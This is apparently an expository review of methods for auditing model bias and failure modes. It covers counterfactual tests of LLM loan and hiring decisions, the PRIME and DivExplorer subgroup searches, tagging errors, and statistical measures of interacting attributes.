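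Some flawed pairs still pass. In one published example of the bias towards formal writing, an applicant requests a loan for a holiday. In the casual version, the applicant wants to relax and have "some great times". In the formal one, the holiday will let "my family and me" recharge, so the rewrite adds a family as well as changing the tone. The Spanish example has a similar problem, because the edited résumé adds experience in translating documents as well as the language.

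The automated judges are only moderately reliable. On 75 pairs, GPT-5.2's quality rating was within one point of a human's 80% of the time. That is a loose standard, because the difference between a 3 and a 4 can decide whether a concept passes. GPT-5-mini agreed with people 84% of the time about whether the reasoning cited a concept as a reason. It mostly erred on the side of caution, and it caused all six misses in the test with planted biases.

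Some inputs are also implausible. In one loan pair, a janitor who earns $156,564 a year wants to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. The model treated the two applications inconsistently, but few applicants resemble this one or would state their ethnicity in the text. Writers also mention white ethnicity less often than minority ethnicity, so the "Caucasian" version may be a more unusual input for the model.

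Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Compared to What?* that language models react to almost any change of wording. Swapping the patient's gender in medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1%. The researchers argue that a gender swap counts as evidence about gender only if it has more effect than a paraphrase of about the same size.

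McNemar's test deals with part of this problem. If a model changes its answers at random, the changes go both ways and largely cancel out in *b* − *c*. Even if most of the 350 discordant religion pairs were noise of this kind, the surplus of about 90 in one direction would still need an explanation. The test doesn't correct for a side effect shared by the rewrites, such as adding a family, that pushes every decision the same way. A control would be useful here, such as running the pipeline on formal paraphrases with the same content, but Arcuschin's group didn't include one.

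Yang and colleagues also reanalysed an older test of discrimination in 70 kinds of decision. With Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black instead of white multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7 on average, but neither this change nor any of the 13 other demographic changes had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase. This is weak evidence that the model is unbiased, because there were only 70 cases and the tests measured the size of a change and not its direction. It does mean that a large raw effect can be hard to tell apart from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

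### Small averages and large effects

The 3.7-point shift is an average over all 2,500 applications, so the effect on some of them could be much larger. Many applications are probably so strong or so weak that religion makes no difference. If it made no difference to 2,250 of them, the shift for the other 250 would have to average 37 points.

Effects on decisions tend to concentrate in borderline cases. Yang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B read biographies and choose between "professor" and "nurse". Changing the subject of a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%. But it changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model usually gave one answer such a high probability that the shift didn't change which one it chose.

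An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. If a formal tone raised approvals by 10 points for holiday loans and lowered them by 10 points for equally common medical loans, the average effect would be zero, and the pipeline would probably drop tone as unlikely to show an effect. The hiring results have a related limitation, because every résumé was for the same software engineering job. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the preference for women might be different for nurses or chief executives.

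An easy first step would be to sort the discordant pairs by attributes already in the data, such as credit score or loan purpose, and see where they cluster. Confirming that two attributes act together would still require four versions of each input, as with darkness and rain in the street photographs.

The Spanish result is a good candidate. It could reflect the value of a second language or an association with Hispanic applicants. In a follow-up with four models and 200 résumés per language, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. That suggests an ethnic association, although none of these results survived the correction for multiple tests. The researchers propose varying the language together with the candidate's name or nationality. The acceptance rates might look like this (the numbers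 are invented):

| | No Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Walsh | 50% | 51% |
| Elena Ramírez | 50% | 57% |

If half the candidates had each name, a test of Spanish alone would find an effect of 4 points, the same as the real result for QwQ-32B. In the four cells, nearly all of that effect comes from candidates with a Hispanic name. If the model valued Spanish purely as a skill, both rows should rise by about the same amount.

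Keita and colleagues used a four-cell design on 300 résumés to find out what caused the salary gap between their male and female versions. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions such as "decisive" or "empathetic", so the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the rest. The male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Without the extra cells, the whole gap would have looked like a response to the candidate's gender.

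Most audits still make one change at a time. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to each patient's description, such as a statement that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter. This can detect an effect of either phrase, but not whether an uninsured patient who needs an interpreter fares worse than one would predict from the two separate effects. Testing every pair takes many more model runs. The 84 loan concepts tested on Claude Sonnet 4 form 3,486 pairs, each pair needs four versions of every application, and the correction for multiple tests would be about 40 times as strict as for single concepts.

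## Searching for combinations of image tags

Searching for combinations takes much less computation in a collection of photographs than in edited versions of loan applications. The classifier labels each photograph once, and then finding its accuracy on photographs tagged both "night" and "rain" only requires counting. Rezaei and colleagues designed PRIME, their alternative to single-concept methods such as Bias-to-Text, to do this counting for millions of combinations.

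### From photographs to tags

PRIME gets its tags from the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), which learned to tag pictures from captioned examples. A photograph of a fox might get the tags "orange", "grass", "trees", "walking" and "zoo". PRIME pools the tags of all the pictures in a class and removes the rare ones, using a cut-off of 50, 100 or 200 pictures depending on the dataset's size. This leaves roughly 100 tags per class.

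Because the images are tagged first and then grouped by those tags, the images in each subgroup share an attribute that a person can name, if the tags are correct. Rezaei and colleagues argue that clusters of similar embeddings often lack such an attribute.

### What counts as a failure mode

Take a set of tags *S*, such as "den" and "hide" for wolves. PRIME finds all the wolf pictures that have both tags, and reports the set as a failure mode if it meets these conditions:

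| Condition | Formula | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Support | *N*(*S*) ≥ *s* | *s* = 30 or 100 pictures |
| Severity | *A*(*S*) ≤ *A*(class) − *a* | *a* = 30 points |
| Minimality | *A*(*S* without *t*) ≥ *A*(*S*) + *b*, for every tag *t* in *S* | *b* = 10 points for two tags, 5 for three, 2.5 for four |

*N* is the number of pictures with all the tags, and *A* is the classifier's accuracy on them. The bicycle classifier's rainy-night pictures would meet all three conditions, because dropping either tag raises accuracy from 40% to about 85%.

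Without the minimality condition, the results would fill up with tags that make no difference. If accuracy were 49% on wolves in dens and 48% on wolves in dens with the tag "brown", then "brown" would only make the description longer.

The condition also removes tags that nearly always occur together. Suppose that a share *p* of the wolves in dens are also lying down. Then

*A*(den) − *A*(den, lying) = (1 − *p*) × [*A*(den, not lying) − *A*(den, lying)]

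If *p* is 90%, a difference of 10 points on the left requires a difference of 100 points in the brackets, so the pair cannot realistically pass. This is reasonable, because a dataset with so few standing wolves in dens provides little evidence about whether lying down matters.

The minimality thresholds are fairly arbitrary, and Rezaei and colleagues call them a sample choice that users can adjust. The 2.5-point threshold for four tags is very lenient in small groups. In a group of 30 pictures, each is worth 3.3 points, so one lucky or unlucky answer can decide whether a tag counts as necessary.

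With 100 tags, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and 3.9 million sets of four. PRIME searches them exhaustively, skipping sets that match very few pictures, and doesn't need the faster algorithms that longer lists of tags require. It stops at four tags because sets of more than five never had enough pictures in these datasets.

### The ape on the branch

The main example in the PRIME paper comes from Living17. The classifier recognised 86.23% of apes overall, but only 41.88% of those with the tags "hang", "branch" and "black". The researchers then measured its accuracy on pictures that they had not used in the search:

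| Tags required | Accuracy on unseen pictures |
|---|---|
| Hang | 70.09% |
| Branch | 69.23% |
| Black | 73.21% |
| Hang, branch | 56.33% |
| Hang, black | 56.25% |
| Branch, black | 54.67% |
| Hang, branch, black | 41.18% |

Each single tag lowers accuracy by 13 to 17 points from the class average of 86.23%, so a search for single tags with a 30-point threshold would miss all three. The pairs lower accuracy by 30 to 32 points, right at the threshold, and the paper describes the pair "black" and "branch" as a failure mode in its own right. All three tags together lower accuracy by 45 points. Removing any one of them raises it by at least 13 points, well above the 5 points that minimality requires.

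These rows overlap, since an ape picture with all three tags counts in every row. Accuracy therefore differs more between pictures with and without a given tag than the table suggests. For instance, if 40% of the pictures with "hang" and "branch" also had "black", accuracy on the other 60% would be about 66%, not 56%. The table shows that the hardest group needs all three tags, but not whether their effects interact or add up.

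The final accuracy of 41.18% is also less precise than two decimal places would indicate. It equals 7 right answers out of 17, so the number of pictures in the group must be a multiple of 17 unless it is nearly 700 or more. The margin of error would be about 17 points either way with 34 pictures and about 10 with 102.

RAM attaches the tag "black" to the whole picture, so the tag could refer to the ape, a dark background or another object. Rezaei and colleagues describe the group as a black ape hanging from a branch, but they acknowledge this problem with adjectives. In one of their fox groups, which has the tags "zoo" and "white", "white" may describe the fox or something else.

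### What the search found in four datasets

The Living17 run covered 88,400 pictures in 17 classes and took less than five minutes. It found 132 failure modes, most of them combinations. The researchers also ran PRIME on CelebA, Waterbirds and Entity13, which sorts ImageNet pictures into 13 broad categories:

| Dataset | One tag | Two tags | Three tags | Four tags | Share with more than one tag |
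|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 36 | 68 | 24 | 4 | 73% |
| Entity13 | 45 | 45 | 18 | 0 | 58% |
| CelebA | 45 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 46% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 81% |

Single tags are still useful, even with a 30-point threshold. For the Entity13 class "accessory", average accuracy was 63.98%, but accuracy on images tagged "brunette" was 19.23%. On images tagged both "brunette" and "swimwear", it was 4.20%.

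The counts overstate the number of separate problems. Among wolves, PRIME reported "den", "den" with "hide", "den" with "lay", and "den" with "floor" and "cub". Minimality does not prevent this nesting, because each added tag makes the group harder. Near-synonyms also inflate the list. For cats, accuracy is 28.57% on both "tiger" with "walk" and "bengal tiger" with "walk", so the two groups probably contain nearly the same pictures. Living17's cats are supposed to be domestic, so some of these pictures may show real tigers with the wrong label. In that case the classifier's answer may be correct, as with the bees that ImageNet's annotators labelled as flies.

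CelebA gives the best argument for looking at single concepts first. The researchers deliberately trained the classifier to associate youth with women and old age with men, so they knew that it would do badly on young men. These are the failure modes they list for young people, where average accuracy was 80%:

| Tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Beard | 32.34% |
| Man, sing | 33.78% |
| Man, sunglasses | 36.11% |
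| Man, microphone | 40.00% |
| Man, goggles | 41.04% |
| Man, laugh | 41.21% |
| Black, goggles | 42.65% |
| Business suit, smile, stand | 51.11% |
| Smile, tie, stand | 58.27% |
| Man, white, stand | 69.32% |

Six of the ten combinations include "man", and three others include a beard, a tie or a business suit. A developer who took the list literally might collect photographs of young men singing, when the classifier needs photographs of young men in general. Bias-to-Text could have captured most of this with the single keyword "man". The combinations do show where the bias is worst, but they are easier to interpret once the broad bias is known.

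Rezaei and colleagues did not run Bias-to-Text on their classifiers. They compared PRIME with two methods that start from embeddings, so the evidence here for combinations over single concepts comes from PRIME's own output. They also say that methods like theirs should be judged partly by coverage, the share of all mistakes that fall into the reported groups, but they focus on whether the failures recur and how well the tags describe them. A list of 132 failure modes could account for most of a classifier's mistakes or only a small part.

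### Whether the failures recur on new pictures

A tag set makes it easy to check whether a failure recurs in new pictures. The researchers selected new pictures with the same tags and measured accuracy again. In Living17, 86.01% of the failure modes still had a drop of at least 25 points, although that percentage doesn't match a whole number out of 132, so the exact count is unclear. In CelebA, with a minimum support of 50, about 79% still had a drop of at least 20 points.

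The size of the drop also carried over reasonably well. Rezaei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.72 between the original and new drops in Living17, and values between 0.60 and 0.85 for Entity13 and CelebA under various settings. They call the two figures "train drop" and "test drop", which suggests that the search used the classifier's training pictures. If so, the search would have no mistakes to find in a network trained until it classifies all those pictures correctly, as Sagawa's group did with Waterbirds.

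To show that extra tags identify harder groups, the researchers took the failure modes with three tags and compared them with groups that needed only some of those tags. The figures are average drops in accuracy on unseen pictures, in percentage points:

| Dataset | One of the tags | Two of the tags | All three tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 8.2 | 17.1 | 26.8 |
| Entity13 | 14.9 | 25.3 | 34.8 |
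| CelebA | 9.0 | 16.8 | 23.3 |
| Waterbirds | 7.2 | 14.4 | 23.4 |

The paper's caption and main text describe the smaller sets of tags differently. The caption refers to pictures with *at least* one or two of the tags, while the main text refers to groups defined by one or two of them. Under the caption's wording, the single-tag result would pool pictures with any of the three tags. That pool could include much of the class and so make the single-tag drop look smaller.

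On either reading, PRIME's selection process guarantees part of the pattern. PRIME reports three tags only if pictures with all three are at least 5 points harder than pictures with any two of them, so the full set had to come out worst on the original pictures. Adding a tag doesn't make pictures harder in general, because it splits a group into pictures with the tag and pictures without it, and the accuracies of the two parts average out to the accuracy of the whole. When the pictures with the tag are harder than the whole group, those without it are easier, but PRIME reports only the harder part.

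The order also held on new pictures, where the search did not guarantee it. The third tag was still associated with a further drop of between 6 and 10 points. However, the absolute drops were smaller. Every group had a drop of at least 30 points during the search, but the averages on new pictures are below 30 in three of the four datasets. As with the shifts measured in language models, chance probably exaggerated some of the original drops.

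This shrinkage probably also explains an oddity in the paper's appendix, which lists many failure modes that seem to break the 30-point rule. All eight listed for landbirds have drops of only 12 to 29 points from an average of 87.41%. For waterbirds, average accuracy was 33.00%, so a 30-point drop would require an accuracy of 3% or less, but the lowest figure listed is 6.67%. The appendix does not state which pictures these accuracies come from. They cannot be from the search if PRIME applied its own rule, so they are most likely from the unseen pictures. The lists for wolves and cats support this. Of their 26 different failure modes, 22 (85%) have a drop of at least 25 points, close to the 86% that the researchers report for unseen pictures.

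If that is right, the lists show in more detail what failed to recur. Cats with the tags "hide" and "stand" had an accuracy of 82.50%, only 7 points below the average for cats. Wolves with the tags "grass", "stare", "hide" and "red" had an accuracy of 66.67%, higher than the 54.86% for "hide" alone, so the combination was no longer minimal.

The 86% figure would not reveal such a case, because it measures only whether a group is still hard. A stricter check would repeat the minimality test on the new pictures for every failure mode. The ape example passes this check comfortably, and the averages suggest that many other sets of three tags would too, but some sets could fail without the averages showing it.

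### The test with generated pictures

Rezaei and colleagues also tested whether a description alone could produce pictures that are hard to classify. For each Living17 class, they chose two failure modes and two "success modes", sets of tags for which the classifier had labeled every image correctly. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions. For example, "black" and "branch" became "a photo of a black ape on a tree branch". The researchers then made 50 pictures for each caption, using an image generator they had fine-tuned on Living17 to match the style of its photographs.

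The classifier did worse on the pictures generated from the failure captions, as it had on photographs. This is good evidence that the tags carry information about what makes an image hard for the classifier, since the generated pictures could not share the accidental features of particular photographs in the dataset. The researchers left out butterflies and dogs because the classifier was almost always right about them.

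The test is weaker evidence for combinations because it compared some of the hardest groups with some of the easiest, so a single difficult tag in each failure caption could have produced the gap. To test whether all the tags were necessary, the researchers would have needed captions that dropped one tag at a time, such as a brown ape hanging from a branch or a black ape hanging from a rope. ChatGPT also applied the ambiguous tag "black" to the ape. If the tag had originally described dark backgrounds, the generated pictures would not test the original combination.

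### When the tags are wrong

To measure RAM's reliability, the researchers checked its tags by hand on 100 butterfly pictures, using a list of 55 tags. Of the tags RAM attached, 86.85% were correct (precision), and it attached 81.85% of the tags it should have (recall).

Such errors add up when a group needs several tags. If errors in different tags are independent, the share of pictures in a group with three tags that really have all three attributes is

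0.8685³ ≈ 0.66

About a third of the pictures in the group would not belong there. By the same reasoning, RAM would find only about 55% of the pictures that do belong. The true figures could be better or worse, because tagging errors are often related, and butterflies may be easier to tag than apes in a dark forest.

Wrong tags usually make a severe failure look milder, because they mix easier pictures into the group. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, write the accuracy problem in terms of error rates:

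observed error = precision × error on correctly tagged pictures + (1 − precision) × error on wrongly tagged pictures

Suppose the classifier correctly labels 60% of the ape pictures that wrongly received one of the three tags. If the whole combination has a precision of 66%, an observed accuracy of 41% would mean an accuracy of about 31% on pictures that actually show black apes hanging from branches.

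Gannamaneni and colleagues measured this effect on CelebA, which has human annotations for comparison. They tested a network that was supposed to recognise the portraits as pictures of people, but often classified people in hats as artifacts. Human annotators had labelled 2,947 pictures as women in hats, and the network misclassified 69% of them. When CLIP supplied the labels instead, the group grew to 7,393 pictures and the measured error rate fell to 38%. Correcting for CLIP's precision raised the estimate to 61%.

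Bad labels can also point to the wrong attribute. Before the correction, the top result was hats with pale skin, and CLIP identifies pale skin poorly. In simulated data, the researchers recovered nearly all the weak groups of one or two attributes when label precision was above 80%. When precision was between 10% and 40%, a search without the correction found only a few of them. Adding the results of a search with corrected error rates recovered most of them, but also produced some false alarms. RAM's precision on butterflies is above 80%, which suggests that PRIME's list of failures is more trustworthy than its exact severity measurements.

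The formula gives a simple correction only if the classifier is about as accurate on correctly tagged pictures of an attribute as on those the tagger missed. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. Blur or bad lighting may cause errors in both the tagger and the classifier. PRIME could then report a combination of tags when the failures are really caused by poor picture quality.

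### What a list of tags leaves out

RAM's tags mostly name what is in a picture, and they can vary widely between pictures. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) argue in *HiBug2* that this makes them unsuitable for forming coherent subgroups. Their method uses a multimodal model to draw up a fixed list of attributes, including background, lighting and resolution, with a few possible tags for each. Every picture then gets one tag per attribute. This would help with the blurred pictures, because the search could then report poor image quality.

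HiBug2 is less strict than PRIME about redundant tags, however. It removes a combination if the model is more accurate on it than on the larger groups that contain it, but PRIME also requires each tag to change accuracy by several points. HiBug2 also accepts groups of as few as 10 pictures. Chen and colleagues found about 500 failing subgroups for CLIP, which is hard to compare with PRIME's 132 because the standards are so different.

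Even perfect tags can miss how things are related. *GH-ESD* (2025) argues that tag-first methods wrongly assume a failure can be split into independent tags. For example, "person", "bicycle" and "road" describe both someone riding a bicycle and someone lying next to one. PRIME's search also has no way to require that a tag is absent. If a classifier misses waterbirds because there is no water, PRIME has to describe the failure indirectly, with tags such as "wood" and "stem".

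In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic problem that the tagging model has no connection to the classifier. Their method works on a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts nameable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. The researchers can change one predicted concept and see whether the chosen class changes.

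One result on Waterbirds shows why this matters for combinations. The network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its mistakes. In one group of failures, it wrongly judged the landbirds to be medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, rising to close to 100% when there is also a lake. The failure therefore involved a real lake and a misperceived size. A tag-first search with accurate tags would not put these birds in a "medium size" group, because they are not medium-sized.

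In other groups, the network recognised every concept correctly and still gave the wrong answer. Konforti and colleagues found an example in a task where the network had to add two handwritten digits. They had coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red. The network failed on uncoloured pairs of ones, even though it recognised each digit, because it had rarely seen that combination in training. PRIME could find this kind of failure if the tags were available and there were enough pictures, but it could not distinguish it from a failure caused by a misperceived concept. The two kinds of failure need different repairs. More examples of the rare pair would help in the digit task, while fixing the landbird failures would take a network that judges size better.

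The same paper independently tests tag-first search, using HiBug2 rather than PRIME. The researchers took ordinary networks trained on four datasets with known failures and looked at ten pictures from the subgroup that best matched each failure. On average, between 25% and 60% of the pictures belonged to the failing group. Konforti and colleagues' own method scored between 78% and 100% on concept bottleneck models, but it had an advantage because those models had learned from concept labels that included the attributes behind the failures. A developer with an ordinary classifier would have to obtain such labels and train a new model, which might make different mistakes from the original.

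## Whether attributes add up or interact

The classifier that Rezaei and colleagues tested was much worse on black apes hanging from branches than on apes with any one of those three attributes. Each attribute might make an ape somewhat harder to recognise, so that all three add up to a severe failure. Or the attributes might *interact*, lowering accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the effects add up, fixing any one of them should help with the combination. If they interact, a developer may need training pictures that have all three attributes.

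### How single attributes can hide a failure

Suppose that two attributes each occur in 20% of inputs, independently of each other. A model's error rate is 80% where both occur and 5% everywhere else. Neither attribute does any harm without the other, but the error rate on inputs with the first attribute is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%

Inputs with the second attribute also have an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% overall. A search for single attributes therefore finds two moderate problems instead of one severe one. This *dilution* happens because inputs with only one of the attributes bring the average down. Rarer attributes dilute the failure more. If each occurred in 5% of inputs, the error rate for inputs with each attribute would be 8.75%, against 5.2% overall, and few searches would report either attribute.

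Some failures leave no trace at all in the single attributes. Imagine a model that reads street signs and fails when the letters are about as dark as the background. Half the signs have dark letters, half have dark backgrounds, and the two are independent. These are its (invented) error rates:

| | Dark background | Light background |
|---|---|---|
| Dark letters | 70% | 2% |
| Light letters | 2% | 70% |

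The error rate is 36% overall, and also 36% for dark letters, light letters, dark backgrounds and light backgrounds, each considered alone. This is an *exclusive or* pattern, in which the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Checking every pair of attributes finds the problem, but searching for single attributes misses it, as does building pairs only from attributes that already have high error rates.

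The effects cancel this perfectly only in a balanced dataset. If 60% of the signs had dark backgrounds, the error rate would be about 43% for dark letters and 29% for light ones, and that gap would at least give a developer a reason to look further.

### Measuring an interaction

The usual measure for two attributes is the *interaction contrast*, which compares four separate groups of inputs:

interaction = *A*(both) − *A*(first only) − *A*(second only) + *A*(neither)

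*A* is the accuracy on each group. For the bicycle classifier, with night and rain as the attributes, the contrast is 40 − 90 − 95 + 96.4 = −48.6 points. Darkness alone lowers accuracy by 6.4 points and rain alone by 1.4, so if the two effects added up, accuracy on rainy nights would be 88.6%. The actual accuracy is 40%, which is 48.6 points lower.

A combination can be severe without its attributes interacting. If accuracy were 95% with neither attribute, 70% with either one and 45% with both, the contrast would be zero. The combination would still pass PRIME's test for a minimal failure mode, because dropping either attribute would make the inputs clearly easier. Passing this test shows that every attribute matters, but not that they interact.

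The contrast assumes that separate effects should add up in percentage points, but it would also be reasonable to multiply ratios or add log-odds. With ratios, if one attribute spoils 20% of the answers that would have been right, and another independently spoils 20% of those that remain, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of its original level. *Log-odds* are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Many classifiers add up evidence on this scale internally, and adding log-odds, unlike adding percentage points, can never give an accuracy below zero.

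The ape figures, which Rezaei and colleagues measured on pictures not used in the search, show how much the choice matters. Average accuracy on apes was 86.23%, which is odds of 6.26 to 1. "Hang" lowers it to 70.09%, or 2.34 to 1, so it divides the odds by 2.67. "Branch" divides them by 2.78 and "black" by 2.29. Dividing by all three leaves odds of 0.37 to 1, or 26.9%. Here are the predictions for every combination on each scale:

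| Tags | Observed | Adding drops in points | Multiplying ratios | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang, branch | 56.33% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| Hang, black | 56.25% | 57.1% | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| Branch, black | 54.67% | 56.2% | 58.8% | 49.5% |
| Hang, branch, black | 41.18% | 40.1% | 47.8% | 26.9% |

For all three tags, the observed accuracy is about a point above the first prediction, 7 points below the second and 14 points above the third. The same pictures therefore show almost no interaction, a harmful one or a protective one, depending on the scale. The PRIME paper presents the result in percentage points, and on that scale the effects of the three tags are very close to additive.

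These figures can't settle whether the attributes add up or interact, because the additive prediction is very sensitive to the class average. The 86.23% average may come from the pictures used in the search, since the paper quotes it alongside an accuracy of 41.88% for the three tags, not the 41.18% from the unseen pictures. For each point the true average falls below 86.23%, the additive prediction rises by two points. If the true average were 84%, the prediction would be 44.5%, and the combination would look harder than expected. The group is also small, which adds to the uncertainty.

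The groups also overlap, and hanging apes are probably on branches more often than other apes. If so, the separate drops for "hang" and "branch" partly measure the same thing, and adding them counts it twice. That would make the predicted accuracy too low and could hide a harmful interaction. A proper test would use eight non-overlapping groups, one for each way of having or lacking the three tags.

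Overlap between groups can hide part of an interaction even when the attributes are independent. For the bicycle classifier, overlapping groups give a contrast of 40 − 85 − 84 + 94 = −35 points instead of −48.6, because the night and rain groups both include rainy nights, which lower their figures.

Some interactions are so large that they appear on any scale. For rainy nights, the three methods predict accuracies of 88.6%, 88.7% and 86.5%, all far above the actual 40%. The street signs are an even clearer case, because dark letters help on a light background but hurt on a dark one, and no change of scale can remove that reversal. For milder interactions, the choice of scale should depend on the purpose. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many extra mistakes a combination causes, while log-odds are often better for studying how the classifier combines evidence.

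### Dividing a failure among its attributes

In tabular data, the attributes are already recorded, whereas image tags have to be guessed. DivExplorer, which Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) introduced in *Looking for Trouble*, searches such data for every combination of attributes above a chosen support. For each combination, it measures *divergence*, the difference between a rate in that subgroup and in the whole dataset.

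Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years. The dataset covers 6,172 people. The false positive rate is the share of those who did not reoffend whom the system had labelled high-risk:

| Subgroup | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.8% |
| African-American men | 15.0% |
| African-American men, no prior offences | 9.7% |
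| African-American men, more than 3 priors | 26.7% |
| African-American men, more than 3 priors, aged 25–45 | 30.8% |

The last group has a divergence of 22 points and makes up 13% of the dataset. Including the women would lower its divergence by only about 1 point, so "male" is nearly redundant. DivExplorer has an optional step that removes such combinations, much like PRIME's minimality condition. For a classifier that predicted who had a high income in a census dataset, this step cut the list for false positives from 4,534 combinations to 40 at a threshold of 5 points.

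The results depend heavily on the minimum support. The COMPAS group above ranked first when the minimum was 10% of the dataset. In *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification* (2021), Pastor and her colleagues lowered it to 1.75%, or about 100 people, and found a false positive rate of 68% for men under 25 with more than three prior offences. This failure is far more severe, but the group makes up only about 2% of the dataset, and the rate is based only on its members who didn't reoffend.

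Pastor and colleagues prove that however you split a group, at least one part's rate differs from the overall rate by at least as much as the whole group's does. This is because the group's divergence from the overall rate is a weighted average of the parts' divergences, and an average can't be further from zero than every number that went into it. The result holds even if you split the group by tossing a coin, so finding a harder group inside a hard group is no evidence that the extra attribute interacts with the others, or even that it has an effect.

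To divide a combination's divergence among its attributes, DivExplorer uses *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games. The idea is to add the attributes one at a time, record how much each changes the divergence, and average over every possible order. For attribute α in combination *I*, with Δ standing for divergence:

Δ(α | *I*) = Σ [|*J*|! (|*I*| − |*J*| − 1)! ÷ |*I*|!] × [Δ(*J* ∪ α) − Δ(*J*)]

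The sum covers every set *J* of the other attributes, including the empty set, and |*J*| is the number of attributes in *J*. The factorials weight each set by its share of the possible orders.

Two attributes can be added in only two orders. For the bicycle classifier, night lowers accuracy by 9 points when added first and by 44 points, from 84% to 40%, when added after rain. Night's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −26.5 points. Rain's is −27.5, and the two values add up to the full 54-point drop.

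The Shapley values for night and rain don't show whether the two attributes interact. Night and rain have separate drops of 9 and 10 points, and the other 35 points come from the interaction (measured on overlapping groups). The Shapley calculation splits those 35 points equally, which gives values of 26.5 and 27.5. Two attributes with separate drops of that size and no interaction would have the same values. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing each attribute's Shapley value with its separate drop. For the apes, the Shapley values are about 15 points for "hang", 16 for "branch" and 14 for "black", close to their separate drops of 16, 17 and 13.

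If two attributes always occur together, each gets half the credit it would have had alone, so an important attribute with a near-synonym can look minor. In the COMPAS group, the number of prior offences contributed most to the divergence, followed by race, and being male contributed little.

### Attributes that matter only in company

A Shapley value measures an attribute's contribution to one combination. Pastor and colleagues also define *global divergence*, which averages the effect of adding an attribute to every combination that could include it. In COMPAS, being African-American had almost as much global divergence as having more than three prior offences, though it had less effect on its own.

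They tested the measure on 50,000 artificial examples with ten attributes, *a* to *j*, each randomly set to 0 or 1. False positives occurred only when *a*, *b* and *c* were all equal, which is close to an exclusive-or failure. By my calculation from the setup, the false positive rate is 100% when all three match, 33% when only two are required to match, and 14% for any single value, the same as for the whole dataset. By chance, irrelevant attributes such as *g* and *h* had larger individual divergences than *a*, *b* and *c*, but global divergence clearly ranked those three highest.

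However, global divergence does not reliably detect exclusive-or failures. For the street signs, adding "dark letters" to "dark background" raises the error rate by 34 points, and adding it to "light background" lowers it by 34, so the average change is zero. The measure worked on the artificial data because it used the false positive rate, which leaves out the true positives. Their share varies between subgroups, so the rises and falls did not cancel. In general, finding an exclusive-or failure requires examining the combinations themselves.

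Looking at every combination also reveals attributes that reduce a failure. Pastor and colleagues call an attribute *corrective* if adding it brings a subgroup closer to the overall rate. In the census data, people with no capital gains or losses who worked in the private sector had a false negative rate 17 points above average. Among those who also had a bachelor's degree, it was 3 points below average.

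"Corrective" can be misleading, because it covers any move towards the average, whether from above or below. COMPAS defendants with no prior offences and less than a week in jail had a false positive rate 4.4 points below average. For the African-Americans among them, the rate was only 0.3 points below average. Race therefore counts as corrective here, even though the African-American defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk more often than the group as a whole.

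### Two misleading cues in one picture

Observational data rarely include enough examples of every combination, so Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built their own dataset, UrbanCars, for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. A classifier must decide whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The researchers pasted each car onto an urban or country background and put an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each matched the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Neither matched in only 0.25% of them, or 20 of the 8,000 described in the paper's supplement.

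An ordinary classifier had an average accuracy of 97.6%, weighted by how common each kind of picture was in training. Accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were.

The 97.6% is an average over all the groups, so testing for an interaction requires the accuracy on pictures where both cues helped, which the weights imply was about 99.2%. Adding the separate drops predicts 69.5% accuracy when both cues mislead, and multiplying the ratios predicts 71.7%. The actual accuracy, 28.4%, is far worse than either. But adding log-odds predicts about 19%, which is below the actual figure. The log-odds prediction is fragile because the easiest group has only roughly 125 test pictures, so 99.2% means a single mistake, and two mistakes would raise the prediction to about 32%.

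Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation of how such a collapse can happen without any interaction inside the classifier. In his simplified model, the classifier adds up the evidence from the true feature and from each cue, and gives the right answer if the total is positive. Suppose that the car itself counts for 2, the background for 3 and the object for 4, with a misleading cue counting against the right answer:

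| Misleading cues | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | Right |
| Background | 2 − 3 + 4 = 3 | Right |
| Object | 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 | Right |
| Both | 2 − 3 − 4 = −5 | Wrong |

A misleading background always lowers the total by 6 and a misleading object always lowers it by 8, so the two effects add up exactly. The interaction appears only when the classifier turns the total into an answer. A test that changed one cue at a time and recorded only the answers would detect no effect from either cue.

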